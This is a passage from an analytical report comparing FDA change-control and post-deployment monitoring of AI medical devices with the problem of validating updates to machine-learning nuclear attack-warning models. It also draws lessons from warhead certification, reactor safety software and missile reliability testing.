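Anyone who saw only the first row might have concluded that chlamydia was becoming less common. When the researchers retested samples by other methods, they found that the variant made up 20 to 64 percent of cases in counties that had used the Abbott or Roche tests, and 7 to 19 percent in counties that had used the third test. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that Sweden missed about 8,000 cases in 2006. Some of the people whose infections went untreated later had ectopic pregnancies or became infertile.

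In 2008, Abbott and Roche released redesigned tests that each also target a second stretch of DNA. Bacteria can escape other tests in the same way. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* describes infections in Finland in 2019 that a different company's test missed, probably because of a single genetic change.

### What is different about an enemy?

Germs can therefore adapt to detectors too. This is more than drift in the sense used above, because the test helps the variant that escapes it to spread. But mutations arise by chance, not intent, and spread only if they help the germ now, so a germ can't save one for an important moment. The Swedish variant had to spread through thousands of ordinary infections, which changed the county statistics. A military, however, can study a detector, prepare a response before the detector enters service, and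 save that response for a war.

Pathogens and enemies can both take years to adapt to a detector. The Swedish variant probably emerged between 2000 and 2002, and by late 2006 it caused most of the recorded cases in one county. In Eritrea, eight years passed between the first rapid tests and the first reports of failure. Developing a new missile can easily take longer than that, but tactics can change much faster. In 2026, Iran altered its launches within days. A plan for attack warning would have to deal with both kinds of change, and annual reviews of updates would be reasonable for new missiles but far too slow for new tactics.

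The most important difference is that the cases a medical test misses can still be examined afterward. The malaria patients in Eritrea were still ill, and their parasites were visible under a microscope. In Sweden, laboratories could rerun the samples on a different test. People in both countries suffered harm before anyone understood the problem, but researchers then learned from the missed cases what the test had overlooked and had material for checking a better one.

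Foreign missile tests and regional wars can provide some data on a warning detector's mistakes. If a satellite misses the plume of a conventional missile, engineers may learn of the mistake from a radar or a crater and can add the recording to their data. They can't collect such data on an evasion method that an enemy has saved for a nuclear attack, because the first recorded case would be the attack itself.

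## What can be monitored once a warning detector is in service?

A medical change control plan still applies after the maker releases an update. Tests before release typically use a few hundred cases, but the device then processes thousands more, including kinds that nobody thought to test. By monitoring those cases, the maker can find faults that the tests missed, then retrain the model or go back to the previous version.

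Suppose an update raises a detector's miss rate from 5 to 7 percent. The update could easily pass a test with a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. After 100 real cases, the maker would expect seven misses instead of five, a difference that could well be due to chance. After 1,000 cases, it would expect about 70 instead of 50. If the true rate were still 5 percent, 70 or more misses would occur in only about one in 300 sets of 1,000 cases, so the maker could withdraw the update with some confidence.

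Gathering that evidence means missing about 20 additional patients, which is the argument for releasing an update in stages. If the first few hospitals see 1,000 cases and the rest see 49,000 in total, releasing the update everywhere at once would lead to about 1,000 additional misses. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) presents limiting people's exposure to a faulty model as a goal of monitoring, alongside measuring how performance changes.

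FDA asks makers how they will track adverse events separately for each update, and what they will do if a version causes more of these events than earlier versions did. It also asks how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the legal definition of an adverse event.

### How well does this work in medicine?

The Mayo Clinic is a good example of careful monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 radiology models that the clinic built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Each begins with a limited release, and full release usually starts at a single site. Automated checks email the staff when a program crashes, and weekly charts show how often each model ran. One week the count for a brain-imaging model fell to zero because somebody had changed the label on a type of scan and the images no longer reached the model.

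These checks help much less with wrong answers. A program can finish normally and still outline the wrong part of an image, and Cook and colleagues write that a human has to notice the error. For three of the models, specialists correct the outlines anyway, and their corrections show where the model went wrong. Even at Mayo, monitoring began in earnest only in spring 2024, more than four years after the first model went into use.

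Other hospitals seem to do less monitoring. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians often check performance by hand and only occasionally, and a shortage of cases with known correct answers makes better monitoring difficult. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* gives a similar account of radiology.

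The national reporting system is supposed to catch problems that hospitals miss. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98 percent of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The makers of these devices may be more diligent about reporting, so the devices are not necessarily the worst.

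Many of the reports were also of little use. None gave the location of the event, and 73 percent did not show whether a health professional had filed the report. Two described deaths, but there was no sign in either case that the device was to blame. The form is poorly suited to learned models, because a model that slowly gets worse for one group of patients has not "malfunctioned" in the usual sense. Babic and colleagues judge the system insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

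*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorization. For 22 of the 43, a search of FDA's reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries found no warning signs. The search was by product name and may have missed some reports, but in many cases something else must have prompted the recall, such as the maker's own testing. Among recalled devices that did have reports, problems with how people used the device were slightly more common than software faults.

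A change control plan also depends on knowing which version was running when something went wrong. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the records linking software versions to later safety events are incomplete. Without that link, a maker may know that patients were harmed without knowing that an update caused it.

FDA has been trying to improve monitoring. A 2025 draft guidance, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, recommends that makers have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Later that year, FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how hospitals and makers measure AI devices in real use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance drops. It acknowledged that many devices are evaluated mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behavior in changing conditions. The request was for discussion only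 and proposed no new policy. By the comment deadline of December 1, 2025, FDA had already authorized dozens of AI devices with change control plans.

Much of this is a failure of effort and record-keeping, since the patients exist and somebody could go back and check them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that a model cleared with no radiologist involved. If the model had wrongly cleared one in 200 of those X-rays, a sample of 2,000 would reveal about ten misses.

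### When the response hides the answer

Some outcomes are harder to check, because an alarm changes what happens next. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis up to six hours ahead. Doctors respond to the alarm with fluids and drugs. If the treatment works, blood pressure never drops, and the alarm looks false.

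Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives alarms for 100 patients. Without treatment, 60 of them would have deteriorated, along with 15 others whom the model missed. Treatment after the alarm saves half of the 60.

| | Without treatment | As the hospital records it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, patient deteriorates | 60 | 30 |
| Alarm, patient stays stable | 40 | 70 |
| No alarm, patient deteriorates | 15 | 15 |
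| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that look true | 60% | 30% |

The model is equally good in both columns. If doctors began to act on its alarms more quickly, the model's recorded performance would fall further, and the maker might withdraw an update that was saving lives. Ansari, Baur and Admon (*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, 2026) simulated this effect. When alarms raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the usual calculation understated sensitivity by about 40 percent of its true value, and the share of alarms that were correct by about 65 percent.

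The most direct remedy is to withhold the alarm for some patients at random and see what happens to them, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on the device. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much the treatment helps and correcting the figures for it. That works only if the estimate accounts for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and nobody can test whether it does.

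A prediction can also make itself come true. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves its heart-lung machines for patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so these patients are not put on the machines and die. A model retrained on that record predicts 0 percent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that a model can stay accurate after release while its use does harm, and that a drop in measured accuracy may be a sign of benefit.

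Hidden outcomes are a small problem for a detector that only looks for missiles in flight. An alarm does not make a missile disappear, and if there was no missile, nothing lands. The problem would be serious for a model that tried to predict an attack before launch. If such a model raised an alarm, US forces went on alert, and the enemy then called off the attack, the alarm would be recorded as false. Retraining on that record would teach the model to ignore the same signs.

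A self-fulfilling false alarm is worse. If leaders launched missiles because of a false alarm, the other side would probably fire back, and the sensors would then record a real attack. Only the timing would show that the alarm came before the attack. No government would withhold live attack warnings at random, and because attacks are so rare, one that tried would learn practically nothing.

### What warning crews can count

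Much about a warning detector can be observed in ordinary service, and the military already has rules for recording it. The best public examples come from theater warning, in SI 534-16 and an earlier directive, U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004). Newer rules may have replaced both.

| What crews can observe | Theater warning practice | What it might show after an update |
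|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Crews report any outage longer than two minutes, with its cause and likely end | The new software crashes or stalls |
| Coverage | A satellite system rates "green" for an area only if two satellites can see all of it | The new version can't use data from some of the sensors |
| Delays | Analysts compare reports with set measures | The new version is slower |
| False reports | Crews cancel them at once by data message and by voice | The new version mistakes other things for missiles |
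| Ordinary launches | A missed launch counts as a mission failure | The new version overlooks some plumes |

SI 534-16 defines a false report as one that does not meet the criteria for release "or that did not occur". A mission failure is a launch that met the criteria but the operator did not report. Crews also log double releases, where one missile is reported under two track numbers, and mistyping, such as reporting a theater missile as a strategic one.

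Small changes in these definitions can affect the record. In 2004, a report counted as false only if it failed the release criteria and described a launch that had not happened. By 2011 either was enough, so the count could have risen with no change in the equipment. The release procedure can also affect the record. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to send a report, but in a crisis the site commander can reduce this to one. An update installed just before a crisis might be blamed for errors that the second action would have prevented.

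Hayes suggests what the instruction's ten censored measures of effectiveness cover. Besides the two delays mentioned earlier, his examples include how long a message takes to reach everyone on the network, how much time remains before impact when the warning arrives, and how quickly crews send a correction when a missile's path or type changes. All his examples measure time. A detector could score perfectly on them and still miss launches, because a missed launch produces no report to time. Other censored measures may deal with errors.

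Theater warning looks better organized than medicine in one respect. Under the 2004 directive, each site's regular situation report lists the software version in use and any anomalous events, so analysts can compare the errors of one version with those of the next.

They would still have to decide what counts as worse. Theater commanders' preference for speed over certainty is reasonable when, as U.S. Strategic Command's *Fact Sheets* explain, the response to a warning may be to evacuate buildings or fire an interceptor. An update that saves 20 seconds but produces a few more false reports might suit a base in the Gulf. The same update could make strategic warning, which uses the same satellites, worse.

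False reports in theater warning may also be frequent enough to track by counting them. Suppose crews issue an average of two a month and an update doubles that rate. After three months they would have issued about 12 instead of six. If the rate had not changed, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of 12 or more. Suppose instead that a strategic detector gives an average of one false alarm every two years and an update doubles that rate. A rule to withdraw any version that gives a false alarm in its first year would remove the updated version 63 percent of the time, but it would also remove a version no worse than the old one 39 percent of the time.

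Engineers could learn more quickly from minor events, the odd detections that crews examine and dismiss before anyone calls a conference. A jump in such detections after an update would be a useful early sign of a problem. Hayes points out that no current daily counts of these events are public, but the military presumably has them.

When a system fault causes false reports, a theater warning crew must stop sending them, if necessary by shutting off its own broadcasts until the fault is fixed. Other sites can cover for it. Shutting off a strategic detector in a crisis would be a much harder decision, which is a good reason to keep an older version ready to take over.

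### Errors that leave no record

Counts kept in service would not show whether an update had made the detector worse at recognizing a nuclear attack. Suppose the old version would miss 5 percent of attacks and the new one 50 percent. After a year in service, both would almost certainly have no misses, because no attack would have occurred. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten years of monitoring would have about a 1 percent chance of including one.

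As in the X-ray audit, engineers could take a random sample of hours in which the detector reported nothing and check them against other sensors. They might well find missed launches, and every regional missile launch adds evidence about plume detection. But they would not find a missed nuclear attack, however large the sample, because none has taken place.

Operators can also monitor the inputs, which does not require known answers. Mayo's system sends an alert when images arrive from an unfamiliar scanner model, and a warning system could do the same for a plume unlike any in its training data. Such an alert shows that conditions have changed, but not whether the detector handles them badly.

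A model's scores can drift without anyone noticing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a nine-year study of models that predict sudden kidney injury. The models could still rank patients by risk, but their probabilities no longer matched how often the injury occurred. Researchers could detect this drift because they knew which patients had developed the injury. If an assessment model gave a 90 percent probability of attack, there would be no collection of similar cases to check that figure against.

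Staged release still helps with false alarms, and would work much as it does in a hospital. SI 534-16 describes two fixed ground sites for the infrared satellites. The sites sometimes run in parallel, with one in charge and the other as backup. Engineers could install an update at the backup site first. If that site reported a launch that the main site didn't, crews could investigate before relying on the update. If it kept doing so, engineers could restore the old version.

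The same precautions do very little against missed attacks. In medicine, the first stage of a release exposes a few patients so that the maker can protect the rest. A three-month trial at the backup site would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of coinciding with an attack, so it would almost certainly end with no evidence about whether the update misses attacks. The update would then move to the main site with any such fault undetected. Rolling back an update protects only later cases, and there may be none after a missed nuclear attack.

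If a satellite model missed the launches, radars would probably detect the missiles several minutes later, so the mistake might shorten the warning rather than eliminate it. Much of the warning system might also survive a small attack. Parts of it are supposed to keep operating throughout a nuclear war, and its sensors for nuclear explosions would show that something had gone wrong. Crews could then switch to an older model before a second strike, though only after the first warheads had exploded.

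### Do exercises and near misses fill the gap?

The military monitors its warning system by running exercises with simulated launches and investigating false alarms. Both are valuable, but they mostly provide information about people and procedures.

Under the 2004 directive, planners of theater warning exercises wrote a script of simulated launches, and the sites added these to the live network, using real equipment and procedures as far as possible. Strategic Command announced the details at least 21 days ahead. Each site called the Missile Warning Center 30 minutes before it started and again five minutes before, and gave the number and type of missiles. Operators began their voice reports with "exercise, exercise, exercise" and kept simulated data separate from real data. Afterwards, every participant gave feedback, and the exercise controller wrote a report if the center had been involved.

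An exercise like this can show that a voice line is dead or that a command center is slow to answer. SI 534-16 tells crews to expect no reply from some users, especially during real events, so it is useful to practice working around them. But everyone knows that the launches are coming and aren't real. A surprise exercise would test the crew better, though after 1979 few commanders would want realistic missiles to appear on live screens without notice.

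How much an exercise reveals about the detector depends on where the simulated data enter the system. Under the directive, U.S. Strategic Command could use a simulation device in place of the sites' own processing equipment. In that case the detector might not run, and the exercise would test only what happens after a report. If planners instead feed simulated sensor data into the detector, they test it, but only against an imagined attack.

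Exercises are better suited to showing how crews respond to a learned model's mistakes. Planners could script a case in which the model wrongly classifies an attack the radar has detected as a false alarm, then see whether the officers notice and how long it takes. The results could justify changing the displays or the training, but they would not show how often the model makes that mistake.

Near misses provide evidence from real events. When no missiles arrive after an alarm, investigators know it was false and can trace the cause. NORAD learned a great deal about its computers and duty officers from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Each false alarm would also provide a correctly labeled example for retraining a learned model.

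However, all of these examples are false alarms. Suppose that a detector gives five false alarms over ten years in which no attack occurs. Engineers then raise the alarm threshold until a replay of those years produces no false alarms. The new version has a better record by every available measure, even if it would now miss a small attack. In theater warning, crews also log missed launches as mission failures, and too many of those would lead engineers to lower the threshold again. The repository of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft defense bill could collect both kinds of error for missile launches, but only false alarms for nuclear attacks on North America.

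## Which parts of the medical plan could still be used?

The best argument for borrowing from the medical plan is that a learned warning model would perform worse over time if engineers never updated it. Its sensors would age and be replaced, and other countries would build missiles unlike any in its training data.

### The cost of leaving a model alone

Warning sensors are starting to change much faster. The Defense Support Program lasted for more than 50 years. The Space Development Agency is adding missile-tracking satellites in low orbit. It plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years, and each batch needs replacing roughly five years after launch, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

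If a retrained model took five years to approve, the satellites that supplied its training data would be due for replacement at about the time it entered service. Five years is the low end of the range that Hart and Goldwater found for warning upgrades in 1980.

Nobody can say from public evidence how quickly a warning model would decay, since no government has announced that it uses one. The malaria tests in Eritrea show that a test can decay even if nobody alters it, because the parasites changed. A hypothetical detector that starts with 95 percent sensitivity to launches and loses one percentage point a year would lose as much in five years, without anyone's approval, as a five-point non-inferiority margin would allow an approved update to lose.

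The usual alternative to a plan is to approve each change individually, and the warning system has a mixed record with this approach. GAO told Congress in 1985 that "lax test procedures" had partly caused the false warnings of a few years earlier. In a report that year, GAO found that false events had continued despite the repairs. Software changes were also difficult because the system did not keep its different functions separate.

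News Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story about a Space Force report, gives a more recent example. The report criticizes a new missile-warning satellite program for a strategy that "prioritises delivery to operations over assured performance". It also warns of "mission-critical defects" that could appear once the satellites are in orbit. The report concerns satellites, not learned models, and the public has only Bloomberg's account of it. But an office that is behind schedule and deciding on one update at a time will be tempted to relax its standards. Agreeing to the standards before anyone has seen the results would make that harder.

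### What works without attack data

Many elements of a medical plan keep engineers honest and organized. These would work for attack warning even though nobody has recorded a nuclear attack.

| Element of the plan | Does it need attack data? |
|---|---|
| A short list of permitted changes | No |
| A link from each change to its tests | No |
| Test sets that developers can't see | No, for launches and false alarms |
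| Refusal to release a version that fails | No |
| Records of which version ran when | No |
| A required sensitivity to attacks | Yes |
| Approval in advance, based on that sensitivity | Yes |
| Correction from experience in service | Yes, for missed attacks |

The link from changes to tests, which FDA calls traceability, can be as simple as a table. Each planned change gets a row, and the columns show which methods the maker will use for data, retraining, testing and release, so a reviewer can see if a change has no test. In a similar table for a warning model, the testing cell would be empty for any change that might affect how well the model recognizes an attack. It would be useful to require someone to sign off on that gap.

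Sealed test sets might be easier to maintain in attack warning than in medicine, at least for launches. IMVARIA reused its 300 patients for Fibresolve because well-diagnosed patients are expensive to find. The Space Force records hundreds of new launches every year, so testers could keep each year's launches away from the developers and retire them after one or two uses. But false alarms are much scarcer, and testers would quickly run out of new ones.

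FDA keeps a version record by writing the plan's title and version number into the letter that authorizes the device. Hays goes further for nuclear command, suggesting that cleared specialists be able to flag or correct an AI system's outputs, with an audit trail for each version. The audit trail would help investigators connect a run of false alarms to a particular update. But the corrections would come from false alarms and ordinary launches, so, like any other feedback from service, they would give retraining no examples of a real attack.

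A less well-known medical rule also deserves copying. A company on the 510(k) route has to compare its device with one already on the market. If that older device has a change control plan, the law requires the company to use the version that FDA reviewed, not one that the maker later updated under the plan. The company can use an updated version only if FDA has cleared it in a new submission. The military could likewise compare every update with the last version that outsiders fully examined, as long as that version can still process current data.

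Refusing a version that fails its tests also carries over well, because the available tests are better at identifying bad models than at confirming good ones. Engineers can reject a model that misses ordinary launches without any attack data, since it would presumably miss the same kinds of launch in an attack. But a model that detects every ordinary launch may still misjudge an attack.

That asymmetry makes advance approval hard to transfer. The FDA can approve a model that doesn't exist yet because it trusts the test the model will have to pass. When a test can only reject models, a plan can keep certain bad versions out of service but can't ensure that the remaining ones will recognize an attack.

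### Three changes to a warning system

How much of the medical plan could still be used depends on the change. The plan relies on answers that can be obtained, plenty of positive cases, a target that doesn't evade detection on purpose, and faults that show up in time to reverse them. Three hypothetical changes meet these conditions to very different degrees.

**Recalibrating a new satellite's background filter.** A background filter removes the steady heat of land, sea and cloud from an infrared image so that a new hot spot stands out. Sensors respond slightly differently from one another, so engineers would want to adjust the filter after each satellite launch and again as the sensors age.

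Engineers could check the new settings against known launches and against other satellites that view the same area. Collecting enough launches may take some time. If one low-orbit satellite has 5 percent of the world's 1,000 annual launches in view, that gives 50 cases a year, slightly fewer than the 59 needed to support a sensitivity of 95 percent. Engineers could pool results from satellites with the same type of sensor, provided that the satellites behave alike. Physics limits how far an enemy can disguise a plume. If the new settings hide some plumes, comparison with neighboring satellites should soon reveal it, and engineers can restore the old settings.

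This is a good candidate for advance approval. The plan would give a permitted range for each setting and require tests on recorded launches before release. FDA already accepts that updates may differ from one hospital to another if the plan explains which local conditions justify this. Tuning a filter for each satellite would be similar.

The plan might still cover retraining a classifier of missile types for theater warning, which tells commanders in a region what type of missile is coming and so roughly how far it can fly. Wreckage, intelligence and the point of impact usually show afterwards which type it was. Recent wars have produced many recordings, but they are unevenly spread across types. If the military has 1,000 recordings of 12 missile types, and 800 of them show the three most common types, the other nine average about 22 recordings each. Classifying all 22 correctly would show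 only that sensitivity for that type is at least 87 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Many of the 22 may also come from the same raid, which would make the evidence weaker.

The enemy can also modify a missile or fire it on an unusual path, perhaps because it has learned how the defenders classify its missiles. The defenders usually discover their mistakes, but they discover some only when a missile lands where nobody expected it.

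A plan could still cover retraining for familiar missiles, with a separate criterion for each type that has enough recordings. Adding a new type should need a separate approval, much as FDA requires a new submission when a manufacturer extends a device that checks feeding tubes to detect collapsed lungs. The approval could also lapse whenever analysts see a missile that doesn't fit any known type.

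Suppose a model combines data from every sensor, and perhaps intelligence reports, to give leaders a probability that North America is under nuclear attack. Engineers want to retrain it so that the probability rises sooner when several sensors agree.

Developers have no attacks on which to test a new version of a warning model. They can check whether its score stays low on days without an attack, but a model that always gave a low score would pass that test. An enemy could study how American leaders react to warnings and design an attack to keep the score down. If the new version was too slow to recognize an attack, nobody would find out until one was under way.

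| | Background filter | Missile types | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can testers get the true answers? | Yes | Usually | Only for days without an attack |
| Are there many positive cases? | Yes, if satellites pool them | For common missiles | None |
| Could an enemy evade it? | Only within physical limits | Yes | Yes |
| Would faults show in time? | Probably | Often, but sometimes after an impact | False alarms would, missed attacks would not |
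| Is advance approval sensible? | Yes, within set limits | For familiar types | No |

Hays reaches a similar ranking by asking instead how bad the consequences of an error would be. He rates routine diagnostics of warning sensors as low risk, software that sorts information for command centers as medium, and automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models as high. None of his categories matches the three changes exactly. The model whose errors could have the worst consequences is also the one nobody can test properly.

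### When a better filter changes the attack score

The three changes belong to one chain. The attack score depends on what the filter lets through, so a filter change approved in advance could also change the score without anyone having approved that.

Suppose the filter assigns a confidence level to every plume it finds. The attack score counts the plumes with a confidence above 90 percent and jumps when there are ten or more at once. With the old filter, half of all real plumes exceed 90 percent. Engineers then recalibrate the filter to separate plumes from sunlit clouds more clearly, and now 80 percent of real plumes exceed 90 percent.

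The new filter passes its own tests easily. It finds every launch that the old one found, with fewer false detections. But in a regional salvo of 15 missiles, assuming for simplicity that their confidence levels are independent, the chance that at least ten exceed 90 percent rises from about 15 percent with the old filter to about 94 percent with the new one. A salvo that probably would not have made the attack score jump now almost certainly will, even though nobody has changed how the score is calculated.

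The change could also go in the opposite direction. A filter that removed very brief hot spots to reduce false alarms might delay the first report of each missile by a few seconds, and a score used to detect missiles appearing together could then respond too late.

In FDA's impact assessment, a maker explains how each change affects the device's other software and hardware. A warning system needs a stricter version, because its parts belong to different organizations. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically, so the same upstream change could have had different effects at different command posts.

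A practical rule would be to judge a change by the most important output it can alter. Engineers could replay recorded data and simulated attacks through the whole chain, once with the old filter and once with the new one, and compare the final scores. If the new scores stayed within a narrow band of the old ones, the filter could be released under its plan. Otherwise, people would have to review the change. Engineers could run this test without knowing whether the old scores were right, so agreement would show only that the new filter made little difference on those recordings and simulations, not that the attack score was accurate.

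### How the United States certifies warheads it can't explode

Other people also have to approve systems without observing the case that matters most. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, yet every year officials certify that its warheads would work.

*Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) describes how scientists certify warheads without nuclear explosions. They test materials and components, run detailed computer simulations, and compare the simulations with results from past nuclear tests. They try to design plenty of margin into each warhead, and other experts then challenge their conclusions. Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, stresses that the final certification is a judgment by experts, as it was when testing was allowed. The United States never tested any warhead design often enough to calculate its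 reliability statistically.

Quantification of margins and uncertainties is one tool for organizing that judgment. In a 2004 review, JASON described it in terms of performance "gates", the steps that must go right for the weapon to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warhead's first stage must deliver at least 100 units of energy to set off the second, and scientists expect it to deliver 130, a margin of 30. They can be fairly confident if their calculations could be off by 10 units, because the margin is then three times the uncertainty, but not if they could be off by 40.

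The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, which Congress requested, found the method sound and valuable. But it said that the laboratories had not finished identifying the gates and their margins, and that the method depends on good expert judgment. The council said the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design was "sufficiently close" to tested ones, and urged them to find ways to measure closeness. According to the National Academies, designers of a replacement warhead under study at the time began with tested designs and raised the energy of the first stage to increase the margin.

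The scientists are in a much better position than people who work on attack warning, because they have records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests and have learned from them where their theories were wrong. When Livermore built its first two-dimensional simulations in the 1960s, past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. Physicists needed about five decades to find out why. Without the test results, they might never have known that their simulations had a problem. The designers of a simulated nuclear attack have no real attack to compare it with.

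Closeness to tested cases would still be a useful idea for plume detection. Detecting a familiar type of rocket on a familiar sensor with a retrained model is close to cases with known answers, but no one has tested anything close to an attack score.

Some critics reject the warhead method. Mark Schneider compares it to putting new aircraft into service without flight tests, and calls certification a "quasi-political exercise". Miller, who was answering Schneider's 2025 paper, helped to create the program he defends, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he told Congress in 1992 that the country was not ready to restrict testing, and changed his mind after seeing the results. He thinks the laboratories' biggest risk now is overconfidence, and that a few demonstration tests could increase it because they would probably succeed.

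The experts have changed too. Before 1992, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, confidence in the stockpile relied heavily on designers who had extensive experience with successful tests, and new designers learned from further tests. Most of today's designers can't have that experience. The director of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, still expressed absolute confidence in the stockpile, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). Admiral Correll endorsed the latest certification and saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026), although President Trump had ordered nuclear weapons tests a few months earlier.

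Experts can also disagree about when to act on a suspected problem. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the government of cutting corners on safety to replace warheads' plutonium cores because of an aging problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. Specialists disagree about how this metal ages even though they can measure it directly, so they will surely disagree about whether a model would recognize an attack.

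The yearly review is probably the part most worth copying. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires each laboratory to use a red team with experts from the other two. The government may also set up a separate team from the rival design laboratory, with access to all past test data, to do its own calculations and experiments. Each year the laboratory heads and the commander of Strategic Command must say whether a nuclear test is necessary and, if so, why other methods would not be enough. They must also report anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately. Congress receives the reports in classified form.

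A similar law for learned warning models would require a commander to tell Congress in writing every year that no data support any figure for the models' sensitivity to a nuclear attack. The yearly statement would make this lack of data harder to forget, though it wouldn't improve the models.

### Reactor software can shut the reactor down

A nuclear power plant's protection software has to stop the reactor when readings such as temperature or pressure leave their safe range. It may run for decades without a serious emergency, so engineers can't wait for one to find out whether it works.

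Nuclear plant engineers test the safety system on simulated emergencies instead of real ones. They know how the plant is built and how heat and water behave, so they can calculate what the sensors would read if a pipe burst or a pump stopped. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A computer can run that many, but the estimate holds only if the simulated emergencies are a fair sample of real ones. British regulators also set their cap at 1 in 10,000, and a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate safeguards.

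The doubts that Littlewood and Strigini raised about test equipment, and Butler and Finelli about independent backups, apply to reactors and attack warning alike.

But reactors are easier in two respects. Accidents such as burst pipes aren't planned to evade the software, as an attack can be. Reactor software can also respond fairly safely to unclear readings by shutting the reactor down, because an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. A warning system has no equivalent response, since treating doubtful signals as an attack risks starting a war by mistake, and ignoring them risks missing a real attack.

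The regulators' cap would still be a good idea. Planners could refuse to rely on a learned detector beyond a modest fixed level, however well it did in simulated attacks. They could keep the older rule-based software running beside it and have crews look into any launch reported by only one of the two systems. The rule-based software would add little if it depended on the same filter as the learned detector.

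### Testing missiles every year for wear

Strategic Command already has a procedure for monitoring nuclear systems for gradual decline, although it covers missiles and bombs rather than warning systems. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy of the command's 2020 instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems.

When a weapon system is new, the armed service that operates it runs enough tests to estimate its accuracy and reliability. Reliability means the chance that a warhead explodes at its target "excluding the effects of enemy action". Each year after that, the service runs more tests, such as missile flights with test assemblies in place of live warheads, to check whether performance has dropped below the original estimates by more than a set amount. Censors removed that amount and the required level of confidence from the public text.

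Detecting a drop in a missile's reliability takes many flights. If reliability fell from 90 to 80 percent, a service would need roughly 70 flights to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent risk of raising the alarm when nothing has changed. At four flights a year, that would take more than 17 years. The real standard must therefore be looser or draw on other evidence, and the instruction allows the services to add results from laboratory tests and training exercises.

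Real cases are easier to collect for plume detection than for the missiles themselves. At 1,000 launches a year, the Space Force would have 70 cases from real launches in under a month.

Several of the instruction's rules would suit a learned warning model well:

- The 2020 revision separates a decline since last year from a decline over the system's whole life. FDA has the same purpose when it asks makers to compare an update with both the previous version and the original.
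- Each service keeps a record of its results in order, with the reason for every failure and every exclusion. Outsiders with access must be able to reproduce the calculated values.
- The missiles that a service tests should, over the years, be a random sample of the deployed force.
- A service that can't run enough tests must ask for a waiver. It has to describe the risk, estimate how large a decline it could still detect, and say what it will do to reduce the risk.

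The waiver rule is especially useful because it makes people quantify what they don't know. For the attack score, they could accurately report only that the tests could not detect any decline, however large.

Hayes criticizes the whole approach. The services also measure how reliably crews receive and carry out a launch order, but Strategic Command leaves this figure out of weapon reliability. In his example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and crews receive and carry out the order 85 percent of the time, so the combined chance of success is only 76.5 percent. He fears commanders who see only the higher figure will trust their forces too much. He adds that AI would need measures the instruction lacks, such as rates of false and missed detections and performance against deliberate deception.

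He also revives an argument that Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, made in 1987. Carter thought that test results can be used to calculate the reliability of a weapon, but not of a command network under nuclear attack. Communications would fail and recover from minute to minute as aircraft moved, satellites lost their ground stations and generators ran out of fuel. Crews would improvise in ways that nobody can rehearse in peacetime. A warning system is part of that network, so a yearly score from quiet days couldn't be used to calculate its reliability under attack.

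| Field | What replaces the decisive case? | What does attack warning lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Past nuclear tests, simulations and expert review | Past attacks to compare with simulations |
| Reactor software | Simulated emergencies and a separate backup | A passive hazard and a safe response to doubt |
| Missile reliability | Yearly flights compared with reference values | A reference value for attacks |

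### What a risk framework would add

None of these methods covers how people behave when a learned model gives them bad advice. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would help with that. It calls for a standard way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and in work on the weapons themselves.

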